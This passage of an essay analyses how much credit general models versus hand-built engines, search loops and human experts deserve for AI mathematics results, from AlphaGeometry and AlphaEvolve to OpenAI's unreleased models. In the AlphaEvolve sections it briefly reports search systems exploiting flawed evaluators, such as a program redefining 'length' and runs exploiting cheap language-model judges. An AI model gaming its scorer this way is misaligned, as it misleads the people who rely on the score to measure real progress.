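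This does not quite show that AlphaGeometry's language model was worthless, because random guessing was paired with a better engine. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can reason about a point that has two names. They also built a harder set of 409 problems and gave each method 1.5 hours on similar hardware, which meant cutting AlphaGeometry's search well below its original size. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random guessing 50% and the heuristics 64%.

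A gold-level score in Olympiad geometry is weak evidence of learning, because the subject suits hand-written rules unusually well. Siddharth Bhat, one of Sinha's co-authors, compares the subject to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room".

### Dividing the credit

The ablations don't show what percentage of the work the engine did. The engine alone solved 14 problems and the full system solved 25, but crediting the engine with 14/25, or 56%, would attribute the other 11 entirely to the language model, which could not have solved any of them without the engine.

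The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with this by averaging what each part adds over every order in which the parts could join. If the engine joins first, it adds 14 problems and the model then adds 11. If the model joins first, it adds none and the engine then adds 25. The credits are therefore

$$\text{engine} = \frac{14 + 25}{2} = 19.5 \qquad \text{model} = \frac{11 + 0}{2} = 5.5$$

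so the engine gets 78%. The two methods differ only over the 11 problems that need both parts, which the Shapley value splits equally.

In AlphaGeometry 2, the symbolic engine's Shapley share is 75% on the 30-problem set and 69% on the 50-problem set. Its simple shares are 50% and 38%.

Some of the inputs are less reliable than others. Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, for Problem 1 of 2020, assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. Correcting the total to 24 barely changes the split. Trinh and colleagues measured the language model's score of 0 using GPT-4, not AlphaGeometry's own model. Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2's models without the engine. Most of the individual steps were valid, but the models could not write a complete proof, so 0 is a reasonable figure for those models.

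It is no longer reasonable for general models. The Gemini and OpenAI models that reached gold level in 2025 solved that year's geometry problem too, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes both as end-to-end natural-language systems. They are not perfect at such proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), experts gave Deep Think's Olympiad version 65.7% on a set of advanced proof problems from several branches of mathematics. But suppose that a model of this kind could solve 20 of the 30 geometry problems alone, and that adding AlphaGeometry's engine brought it to 25. The engine's credit would fall to

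$$\frac{14 + (25 - 20)}{2} = 9.5$$

or 38%, although nobody had changed a line of the engine. Credit of this sort describes a particular combination of parts, and it goes out of date when one of them improves.

The calculation also leaves out the engine's part in training. AlphaGeometry's language model would not exist without the engine, so the ordering that adds the model first is partly fictional. In addition, the calculation compares the model with no substitute, rather than with the simplest one. The model added 11 problems on that basis, but only 7 compared with human heuristics, and it might have added none compared with random points and a better engine. Both considerations reduce the credit due to learning. However, the count treats all problems as equal, and the three solved problems that human contestants found hardest all needed points from the language model.

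### When the language model plans the proof

In late 2025 a larger language model did more of the work. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, which is built around a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate claim for an engine to prove. It uses the result in its next attempt, continuing for up to 200 steps. InternGeometry trained on only 13,000 geometry examples. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 44 of the 50 Olympiad problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2.

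The intermediate claims contribute a good deal to the score. When Zhao and colleagues limited the model to adding points, as AlphaGeometry's model does, the score fell to 35. The model therefore plans proofs as well as adding points to diagrams.

But InternGeometry still needs a hand-built engine, one with more features than AlphaGeometry's. It extends Newclid, an open-source replacement for AlphaGeometry's engine that also combines geometric rules with linear algebra. Zhao and colleagues added support for giving one point two names, a procedure that adjusts a whole diagram to fit several conditions at once, and standard theorems such as Menelaus's theorem and the power of a point. The engine also supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning.

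AlphaGeometry 2 could express but not solve the two extra problems that InternGeometry solved, from 2018 and 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues attributed these failures to their engine, which lacked advanced techniques such as inversion and the radical axis. The new theorems in InternGeometry's engine might have helped, but the language model seems to account for much of the 2018 success. Zhao and colleagues report that the agent found an unusual set of extra points for that problem and finished with basic theorems and angle-chasing.

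A hand-built engine can limit a system even when the model inside it is fairly general. The six problems that InternGeometry missed are the same six that AlphaGeometry 2's language could not express. Most are inequalities or concern an arbitrary number of points. A reasoning model can discuss an inequality in English, but InternGeometry's model had to submit its work to an engine that could not express one.

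Systems that work in Lean also relied on geometry engines for a time. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that a separate program, Seed-Geometry, instantly solved the geometry problem at the 2025 Olympiad, while ByteDance's Lean prover attempted the others. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the prover's successor still left that problem to Seed-Geometry. For mixed systems like these, it makes more sense to apply the criterion to each problem than to the medal.

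### Do Lean and Python count as engines?

AlphaProof contains no geometry engine, but it cannot prove anything without Lean, which people wrote. On a strict reading, AlphaProof fails the criterion too.

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, never suggests a step, so it contributes to the reliability of AlphaProof's results but not to their ingenuity. Some of Lean's tactics, however, find pieces of a proof. The tactic `linarith`, for example, proves linear inequalities. Given $2x + y \le 4$ and $x - y \le 2$, it can establish $x \le 2$ by adding the two inequalities and dividing by 3, without the prover having to specify those steps.

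The `linarith` tactic works much as AlphaGeometry's engine does with linear equations. Trinh and colleagues draw the comparison themselves, describing earlier systems in which a language model supplies a creative term and a tactic does the routine work, such as `nlinarith`, which handles some non-linear inequalities, or `ring`, which simplifies algebra. The two differ in scope, because `linarith` contains nothing specific to Olympiad problems and is equally useful in a proof about prices or computer programs. It also fills only small gaps, whereas AlphaGeometry's engine solves nearly half of its test problems unaided. AlphaProof's developers could measure how much it depends on such tactics by running it without them.

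The same question applies to a reasoning model that runs Python. Python has no rules about geometry or any other subject. If the model writes a program to test a thousand cases, the idea of testing them came from the model. But the model can also use Python to call software that other people wrote, and if it sends a geometry problem to AlphaGeometry's engine this way, it is using a geometry engine.

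A workable line therefore depends on what a component does, however the system reaches it. A hand-written component should count against generality when both of these are true:

- Its rules are about the objects of one domain, so that people would have to replace them before the system could work in another.
- It finds steps of the solution, and does not merely check or carry out steps that the model chose.

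| Component | Rules for one domain? | Finds steps? | Counts against generality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | Yes | Yes, all the deductions | Yes, heavily |
| InternGeometry's engine | Yes | Yes, between the model's claims | Yes |
| Lean's kernel | No | No | No |
| `linarith` and similar tactics | No | Yes, routine ones | Slightly |
| Python running the model's own code | No | No | No |
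| Python calling a geometry solver | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AlphaProof passes this criterion, or nearly does, although it can only prove theorems. As with translation, a failure is more informative than a pass because it identifies work that people would have to repeat in other fields. Trinh and colleagues write that applying AlphaGeometry's method to a new field would require a formal version of the field's objects, a way to generate random starting points, a symbolic engine, and a procedure for tracing the engine's conclusions back to their premises. They expect each to be difficult even within mathematics. It is doubtful that anyone could write a suitable engine for law or medicine.

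Systems that combine general tools with a small set of domain rules are the hardest to class as generalist or specialist. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses general language models to prove geometry theorems in Lean. The only part specific to geometry is a toolkit of hand-written lemmas, which mostly translates statements about points and circles into polynomials. Two general algebra programs, Singular and SymPy, then search for a way to combine the known equations into the desired one, and Lean checks the result.

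With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the full system proved 73 of 231 statements. It proved 29 without the general algebra programs, and 19 without either those programs or the toolkit of geometry rules. The first removal lost 44 proofs and the second only 10, but this split depends on the order of removal, as it did for AlphaGeometry. The toolkit provides the polynomials that the algebra programs work on, so removing it first would probably have lost many of the same 44.

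Shen and colleagues also kept all the tools and changed only the language model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved 175 of the 231, more than twice as many as with the weaker model. MechGeo relies on hand-written mathematics at nearly every step, but most of its best score depends on the stronger general model.

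## Does a search program around a general model make the whole a specialist?

MechGeo gives a general language model tools for geometry. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also uses general models, but the search program around them has no subject-specific rules. AlphaEvolve is hard to classify because its models are general, but the whole system accepts only problems whose solutions a program can score.

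### One run of AlphaEvolve

Suppose a mathematician wants a graph, which is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. It must have 50 points, no triangles and no loops of four edges, and otherwise as many edges as possible. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, use this problem to explain the idea behind AlphaEvolve. The user supplies three things:

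- a problem statement in ordinary language, with any advice the user can offer;
- a starting program, usually a naive one, that outputs some graph;
- an evaluator, which runs a program and scores the graph it produces.

The evaluator could compute

$$s = e - \lambda\,(t + f)$$

where $e$ is the number of edges, $t$ the number of triangles, $f$ the number of four-edge loops and $\lambda$ the penalty for each forbidden shape. The run then repeats four steps:

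1. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better-scoring programs so far and puts them in a prompt with the problem statement.
2. Gemini proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores its graph.
4. AlphaEvolve stores the program with its score, and high scorers become the basis for later changes.

A run can call Gemini thousands of times over several days. Gemini's weights stay the same throughout, and only the stock of programs improves.

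The search could also add and remove edges directly, which takes far less computation per step. One reason to search among programs instead, given by Georgiev and colleagues, is that many elegant objects have short descriptions in code, whereas the many mediocre graphs in which an edge-by-edge search gets stuck may have none. The best graph for this problem, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has such a description. It joins every point to exactly seven others and has 175 edges.

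For most problems the team used a variant in which the programs are themselves search procedures. Each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to Gemini can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

### Many subjects, one kind of problem

One argument for calling AlphaEvolve a generalist is that it uses ordinary Gemini models. Google DeepMind did no further RL on the problems that AlphaEvolve was to solve, although Gemini's own training probably included RL on programming. Another argument is that AlphaEvolve has a far wider range of uses than AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), AlphaEvolve's white paper describes work on data-centre scheduling, circuits for AI chips, the efficiency of training language models, and mathematics. A user can move from one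 of these to another by replacing the three inputs, without training anything.

But all of these uses have an evaluator. Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve is "not a general-purpose solver" even for mathematics. Its developers designed it mainly to construct objects with good numerical properties. For example, one arrangement of circles proves that circles can fit together at least that tightly. Proving that they can't fit more tightly requires an argument about every possible arrangement, and AlphaEvolve's loop isn't designed to find such an argument.

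The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some solved and some open. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, and the team also reports where it failed. AlphaEvolve did best when the score rose smoothly as solutions got better, and when the answer needed only the right combination of standard ideas. The team thinks it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

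They also compared an expensive language model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. On an inequality from analysis, runs with the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap runs cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much, and the cheapest way to beat the published record cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model could not reach the most elaborate constructions. So the general model matters most on difficult problems, which are the ones likely to become milestones.

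### The evaluator as a translation

Writing an evaluator is a kind of translation, as stating a problem in Lean is, and mistakes in it can be costly because the search favours anything that raises the score. In the graph problem, suppose the user sets $\lambda$ to 0.001. The graph that joins every point to every other has 1,225 edges, 19,600 triangles and 690,900 four-edge loops, so it scores

$$1{,}225 - 0.001 \times 710{,}500 = 514.5$$

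while the correct answer scores 175. Any $\lambda$ above 1 avoids this, because deleting an edge from a forbidden shape then always raises the score.

Real runs go wrong in less predictable ways. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that tested only at certain points a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere. A mathematician interviewed by Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, described a program that defined its own type of list and redefined "length" for it.

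An evaluator can also be correct but unhelpful. One of the 67 problems concerns cylinders that all touch one another. A score that counted the touching cylinders would have been accurate, but it could not distinguish a near miss from an arrangement that was far off. The team had more success with a score based on the distances between the cylinders. Someone writing an evaluator does more than someone stating a problem in Lean, because they also decide what counts as progress.

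How much human work this takes depends on whether one counts setting up a single problem or learning how to set up problems at all. Georgiev and colleagues put the average preparation at no more than a few hours per problem. Bäuerle and colleagues, who studied how people use AlphaEvolve, report that Google DeepMind's in-house experts spent many months learning which constraints and scores led to valid solutions. For kissing numbers (how many equal balls can touch a central one without overlapping), for example, asking for an arrangement directly worked less well than asking for a time-limited search in which the arrangement and the search program improved together.

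Google DeepMind then put these lessons into an assistant that drafts the inputs from a short description. Eleven outside mathematicians used it for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Some of them rarely wrote code, and one said that having to write code would have stopped the work. A machine can therefore do much of the translating. The assistant's drafts were sometimes wrong, though, and the mathematicians still had to notice when a rising score had stopped measuring what they wanted. They often ran a short experiment, changed the goal and started again.

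### How much does the search program add?

If AlphaEvolve's results depended on an elaborate search program, that would be a reason to credit the search program more than the general model inside it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested systems of this type against two much simpler procedures. In independent sampling, a language model writes many separate programs and the best one is kept. In sampling by rounds, the model is also shown a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores.

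AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the mathematics comparison used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. The table shows how often each simple procedure matched or beat the purpose-built one.

| Task and limit | Purpose-built system | Independent sampling | Sampling by rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds, $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
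| Designing scaffolds for AIME contest questions, about 50 to 90 evaluations | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

In the third task, each system designed a scaffold, a program that controls how a language model is called and what is done with its answers. None of the scaffolds clearly beat a simple one that sends the model the same question ten times and takes the most common answer. The systems had chosen their designs by testing them on so few questions that luck largely determined which looked best.

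On mathematics, sampling by rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, probably with a much smaller budget. Three of those four results were ties or differed too little to count. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve was far ahead, with 593 balls against 438 for both simple procedures and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. The experiment ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. It supports the conclusion that elaborate search is often unnecessary, but it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's search never matters.

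In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 such runs from four open-source systems. They then took programs from the middle of some mathematics runs and tuned only the numerical constants, using a standard optimization method with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run, so much of the later search on these problems apparently achieved no more than tuning could have. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent.

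The general model can therefore do a lot with a very simple program around it, which favours classing AlphaEvolve as a generalist. Such a setup still needs an evaluator, because even independent sampling requires something to pick the best program.

### Whose achievement is the result?

Gideoni and colleagues also changed one of the problems, an "uncertainty inequality" for which a smaller bound is better. AlphaEvolve had used a formulation that mathematicians published in 2017, and had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni's team rewrote the problem so that it was easier to optimize and covered a larger class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple procedures then all reached 0.3482, for $20 each. The new formulation lowered the bound by roughly twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had, and the choice of search program made no difference.

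Experts can help with far less than a new formulation of the problem. A Nikodym set in a plane of $q^2$ points contains, for every point of the plane, all the other points of some line through it, and the aim is to make the set small. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of $q \log q$ points. Georgiev and colleagues then gave it the hint that about $q^{3/2}$ points could be left out, which is far more when $q$ is large, but no method for doing so. It soon found such sets. They also report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

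The experts did only part of the work, since reaching 0.3482 took a search as well as a good formulation. On a related problem in four dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a construction close to one in a paper the team had not supplied, and slightly refined the result. The team thinks people could have found this construction by trial and error, but that it would have taken a long time.

The person who framed the problem and the general model that wrote the code share the credit for such a milestone, in proportions that vary by problem. Readers of "AI improves a mathematical bound" can reasonably infer that general models write good search programs, but the result is much weaker evidence that these models can decide what to search for. Gideoni and colleagues ask researchers who announce a discovery to state what expert knowledge it required, which would let readers separate the person's contribution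 from the model's.

### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, is mixed in a different way because it can combine a general model with a specialist prover. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe four versions in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Each version takes a Lean file with a gap where the proof should go, and the user marks which parts the system may change.

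| Version | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A (basic) | Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the proof, Lean reports errors, and Gemini tries again |
| B | Version A, with AlphaProof available to prove or refute intermediate claims |
| C | Version A, with an evolutionary search over unfinished proofs, modelled on AlphaEvolve |
| D (full) | All of the above |

The evolutionary search needs scores, but Lean can only check whether a proof is complete. In versions C and D, a cheaper Gemini model therefore ranks unfinished proofs by how clear, plausible and original they look. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and usually continues from highly rated proofs.

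The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The full version also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. People had written the Lean statements of the Erdős problems, while Gemini translated the sequence conjectures into Lean.

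Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran simpler versions on the nine Erdős problems. The basic version, which had neither AlphaProof nor evolutionary search, solved all nine. AlphaProof alone solved none, and neither did the basic version with smaller Gemini models. Solving these problems therefore required the strong general model but not the specialist, AlphaProof, even though the system is named after it.

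The comparison calls for caution because AlphaProof ran in its cheaper search mode, without test-time RL. The full version had also already solved all nine problems, so we can't tell from them how the two would differ across all 353. The additions also helped on the hardest problems. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of them, though only about half as cost-efficient on most of the others.

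A later comparison narrows that advantage. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave the same Gemini model a simple loop with better tools for working in Lean. Across five of the Erdős problems, a single attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full version of Nexus. On a sixth, Problem 125, all 16 attempts failed because Lean timed out, and Nexus kept its lead.

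The program around the model still mattered a lot. With one Gemini model, h1 solved 69 of 100 university contest problems, but only 49 when Moalla and colleagues removed its tools for searching Lean's library, inspecting definitions and testing fragments of proof. A scaffold's effect on the score is nevertheless a poor measure of how specialized the system is, because looking things up, testing small pieces and reading error messages are ordinary programming habits, and a similar loop could be used for software. A scaffold makes a system narrower when it restricts the problems the system can take. h1 is also restricted in this way, since it works only on statements in Lean.

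### Breadth of subject and breadth of problem form

"Many unlike tasks" can mean tasks from many subjects or tasks of many forms. A system can have one kind of breadth without the other, as AlphaEvolve and Nexus both do.

| System | Subjects | Form of problem it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Plane geometry | A statement in its own formal language |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Many branches of mathematics, and some questions from quantum optics | A precise claim in Lean |
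| AlphaEvolve | Mathematics, scheduling, chip design, training of language models | A goal that a program can pursue and an evaluator can score |
| Gemini alone | Nearly any | Nearly any request in words |

Neither Nexus nor AlphaEvolve is simply more general than the other. Epoch AI requires Lean proofs for one of its collections of open problems, and notes that this format admits any problem whose statement someone can formalize. Within mathematics, that includes claims about all possible packings, which AlphaEvolve's loop cannot settle. Outside mathematics, AlphaEvolve has the wider reach, because a data centre's schedule is easy to score but there is no theorem to prove about it.

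People can widen the form of task a system can handle by connecting it to other systems. In work on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, Gemini Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. The proof in four dimensions used more advanced mathematics and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

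For a forecast, the form of the problem is often a better guide than its subject. AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics is decent evidence that similar systems will do well in chip design, a very different subject, because engineers can simulate a circuit and measure it. It is poor evidence about medical treatment, because no program can reliably score a proposed treatment within minutes, and a trial on patients takes far too long for a search that needs thousands of evaluations.

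Developers could try to get around this by using a language model as the evaluator, since it can evaluate almost anything. This is safe in Nexus because the model's rankings only decide which unfinished proofs to pursue, and Lean still checks the final proof. A bad ranking wastes money but cannot produce a false theorem. In law or medicine there would often be no such check, and Georgiev and colleagues found that when an evaluator relied on answers from cheap language models, AlphaEvolve learned to exploit their mistakes.

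## What can be checked when a laboratory does not publish its training?

OpenAI's score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is harder to classify than AlphaEvolve's results because the company has published very little about how it built the model. The model worked from the official problem statements in two 4.5-hour sessions, without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement by Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher behind most of the work. Wei wrote that the team had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but by advancing general-purpose reinforcement learning and giving the model more time to think.

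Wei described a method, and a general method can produce a narrow model, as AlphaZero's did. General-purpose RL could also have included weeks of training on Olympiad proofs. Wei's colleague Noam Brown described the model itself, writing that "this isn't an IMO-specific model". Such a model could still have had a lot of practice in mathematics, as DeepSeek-R1 did without being built for any one contest.

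### What the team said later

Wei, Brown and their colleague Sheryl Hsu gave more detail in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They were the core team, and the final push took about two months, though they relied on other groups at OpenAI for pretraining, RL and computing. Earlier RL had mostly used tasks that a program can mark, whereas Wei's technique was meant for tasks that are hard to verify, such as proofs several pages long. Wei said the team avoided Lean because informal reasoning can be applied to much more of the world than can be formalized. Hsu said there was "nothing that's very bespoke to IMO".

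The short schedule mildly supports this, but specialised training can also be quick when it starts from a good general model, as QED-Nano's did. Brown had earlier spent years on systems that played only poker or the board game Diplomacy, and did not want to build another system for a single task.

Two other details make the claim harder to interpret. Brown said that the team had also scaled up parallel computing, with "a multi-agent component", but declined to explain the techniques. So the model used no outside tools, but the system was probably more than one model writing one answer, and we can't tell how much the surrounding program contributed. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei was asked how the team had trained the model, and explained only that reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour. The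 article's introduction describes a bet that Olympiad problems could be used to train a model to think for hours. If that is accurate, OpenAI clearly did domain-specific RL, but the wording is the journalist's, and neither Wei nor Hsu confirms it in the interview.

### What outsiders could test in 2025

Outsiders could check OpenAI's proofs because Wei posted them online. OpenAI had hired three former Olympiad medallists to mark each proof, and they agreed on every score, but anyone who doubted their marking could mark the proofs again.

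Nobody outside the company could confirm the other claims, including the time limit, the absence of tools, and how the system chose which proofs to submit. OpenAI did not release the model, so outsiders also could not test it on tasks other than mathematics, such as drafting a contract. The evidence for a very good score in mathematics was strong, but the only evidence for generality was statements by the people who had built the model.

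The Decoder lists questions from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, about the model's architecture, its training data, the cost per problem, and whether the results would transfer to other sciences. OpenAI had not answered them when the article appeared. Other sceptics doubted that proofs are hard to verify, since experts can normally agree on whether a proof is correct. Wei partly concedes this in the Scientific American interview, where he calls mathematics a good proving ground because it is "fairly objective" and adds that readers would disagree more about a poem. A technique that works on proofs may therefore work less well on contracts or essays, where even experts disagree about what is good.

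#### Later evidence

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is about its training method. According to The Decoder, Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said that the RL system used for the Olympiad model had also helped to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and a model that came second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, a programming contest in which it wrote code for nearly ten hours. If so, one training system produced good results in three fairly different kinds of work, but this doesn't show that the Olympiad model could do the other two. Hsu said that the new capabilities were not in GPT-5 but that OpenAI hoped to build them into later models. Those models have been broad, though it's hard to know how much the Olympiad work contributed to them.

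OpenAI's next test in mathematics was First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose answers mathematicians had found but not published, so that no model could copy them. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of OpenAI's ten attempts were probably correct, and that experts had rejected one in which the company had been confident. OpenAI says it prompted several versions of the model during training, sometimes suggested strategies, and for some problems used human judgement to pick the best of a few proofs. It admits that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. The Stack adds that the researchers kept no clear record of the transcripts. Readers can judge the proofs, but they can't separate the model's contribution from the staff's or tell which version of the model produced each proof.

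OpenAI made the clearest statement about generality in May 2026, when one of its internal models disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs of points, among $n$ points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. The model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$, and Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model "rather than from a system trained specifically for mathematics". It also says it did not build a scaffold to search through proof strategies or aim the model at this problem in particular.

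The statement that the model was not "trained specifically for mathematics" is more useful than a general remark about methods because it is specific enough to be wrong. But it could mean either that the model did not train only on mathematics, which would also be true of DeepSeek-R1, or that OpenAI gave it no special training in the subject. Under the strict criterion, the model would be a generalist only in the second case.

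Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Thomas Bloom, had called earlier claims about GPT-5 "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*. This time he accepted the result and gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. Experts can thus correct a laboratory's claims about its theorems, but they had no comparable way to check what it said about the model.

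### OpenAI's internal model of late 2026

OpenAI's largest results so far came from another unreleased model, which it had been training since 28 August 2026 and describes as far more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September the company set it to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. About 100 agents, or copies of the model working together, first settled a question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours.

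A month later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from the model on a much wider range of questions, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

| | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | The 372 problems, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 in the successful group | Usually one |
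| Human guidance | Staff redirected agents and passed on promising ideas | Usually a single prompt |
| Computing | About 130 billion tokens of output | On average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Problems attempted | The open Millennium Prize problems and several others | About 4,000 |
| Published record | The proof, a Lean version and a description of the run | The manuscripts, many Lean versions, and prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results |
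| Share of mathematics in training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The October results are better evidence about the model than the September work on Navier–Stokes, though Navier–Stokes is more famous. In September, staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, told them about the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others. These methods could be used in any field, so they do not make the system a specialist, but they make it hard to say what one copy of the model would have achieved.

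The Navier–Stokes work was also expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison used the public price of GPT-6 Astra to estimate that the whole effort cost $15 million, and at that price the Navier–Stokes part would come to about $6.5 million. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) puts the average cost of an October result very roughly at between $100 and $1,000. A law firm might spend that much on a difficult question, so the October results are also more relevant to what the model could do in ordinary work.

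The average doesn't cover every result, however. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from outside OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more computing. A reader who wants to use a particular theorem as evidence has to find out how OpenAI obtained it.

#### How often the model succeeded

The October release included the number of problems attempted, which OpenAI had left out of an announcement in August. It had then published solutions to ten old problems and said that each cost less than $2,000, but as Willison (2026) remarked at the time, it did not say how many others it had paid for without success. A Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500, which would be a success rate of about 2%.

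For October, the rate is 372 out of about 4,000, or 9%. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, so the rate for those is

$$\frac{0.63 \times 372}{4{,}000} \approx 6\%$$

This is remarkable for open research problems, but we can infer little about generality from it without a breakdown of the roughly 3,600 failures. The model would look general by Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's measure if it mostly failed on the hardest problems in every field, but more like AlphaProof if it failed on nearly everything in certain fields.

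The verification is uneven too. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, that OpenAI had withdrawn three, and that fourteen others had needed repairs. These errors affect how many theorems the model proved, but hardly affect whether it is a generalist.

#### What OpenAI discloses about training

OpenAI does not say in either announcement how far it trained the model for mathematics. In September, it mentions "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks, including mathematics", which suggests that it also tested other abilities, but it does not name them. It also says that it replaced the model during the run with a version that had been trained further, but does not describe the extra training. In October, it discusses computing, prompts and verification, and calls the model an "internal frontier model". Neither announcement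 repeats the assurance from May that the system had not been "trained specifically for mathematics".

This silence could mean that OpenAI trained the new model more heavily on mathematics, that it thought the point too obvious to repeat, or that it does not want competitors to know its training method. Given how laboratories normally train reasoning models, OpenAI very likely used some RL on mathematics. It is unclear whether this was a small part of a broad programme or the main reason for the sudden improvement.

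A dispute over credit illustrates the gap in the record. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had worked on related equations for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. According to Buckmaster, whom Willison quotes, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, then did not answer a second question about training. OpenAI says in its announcement that nobody on the project saw the pair's work before they released it. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but cannot rule it out. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the company also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

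Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no evidence that the private drafts had trained the model, and OpenAI points out that the two sides proved different results. Training still matters when interpreting the milestone, because a model trained on drafts about the same equations would have needed less general ability to complete the proof. Outsiders cannot tell from the proof whether that happened.

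### Does success in many technical fields show generality?

The October manuscripts cover much of mathematics. A partial index in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics, and 26 in areas such as logic, quantum computing and probability. The results include faster algorithms, limits on what algorithms can do, and a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours.

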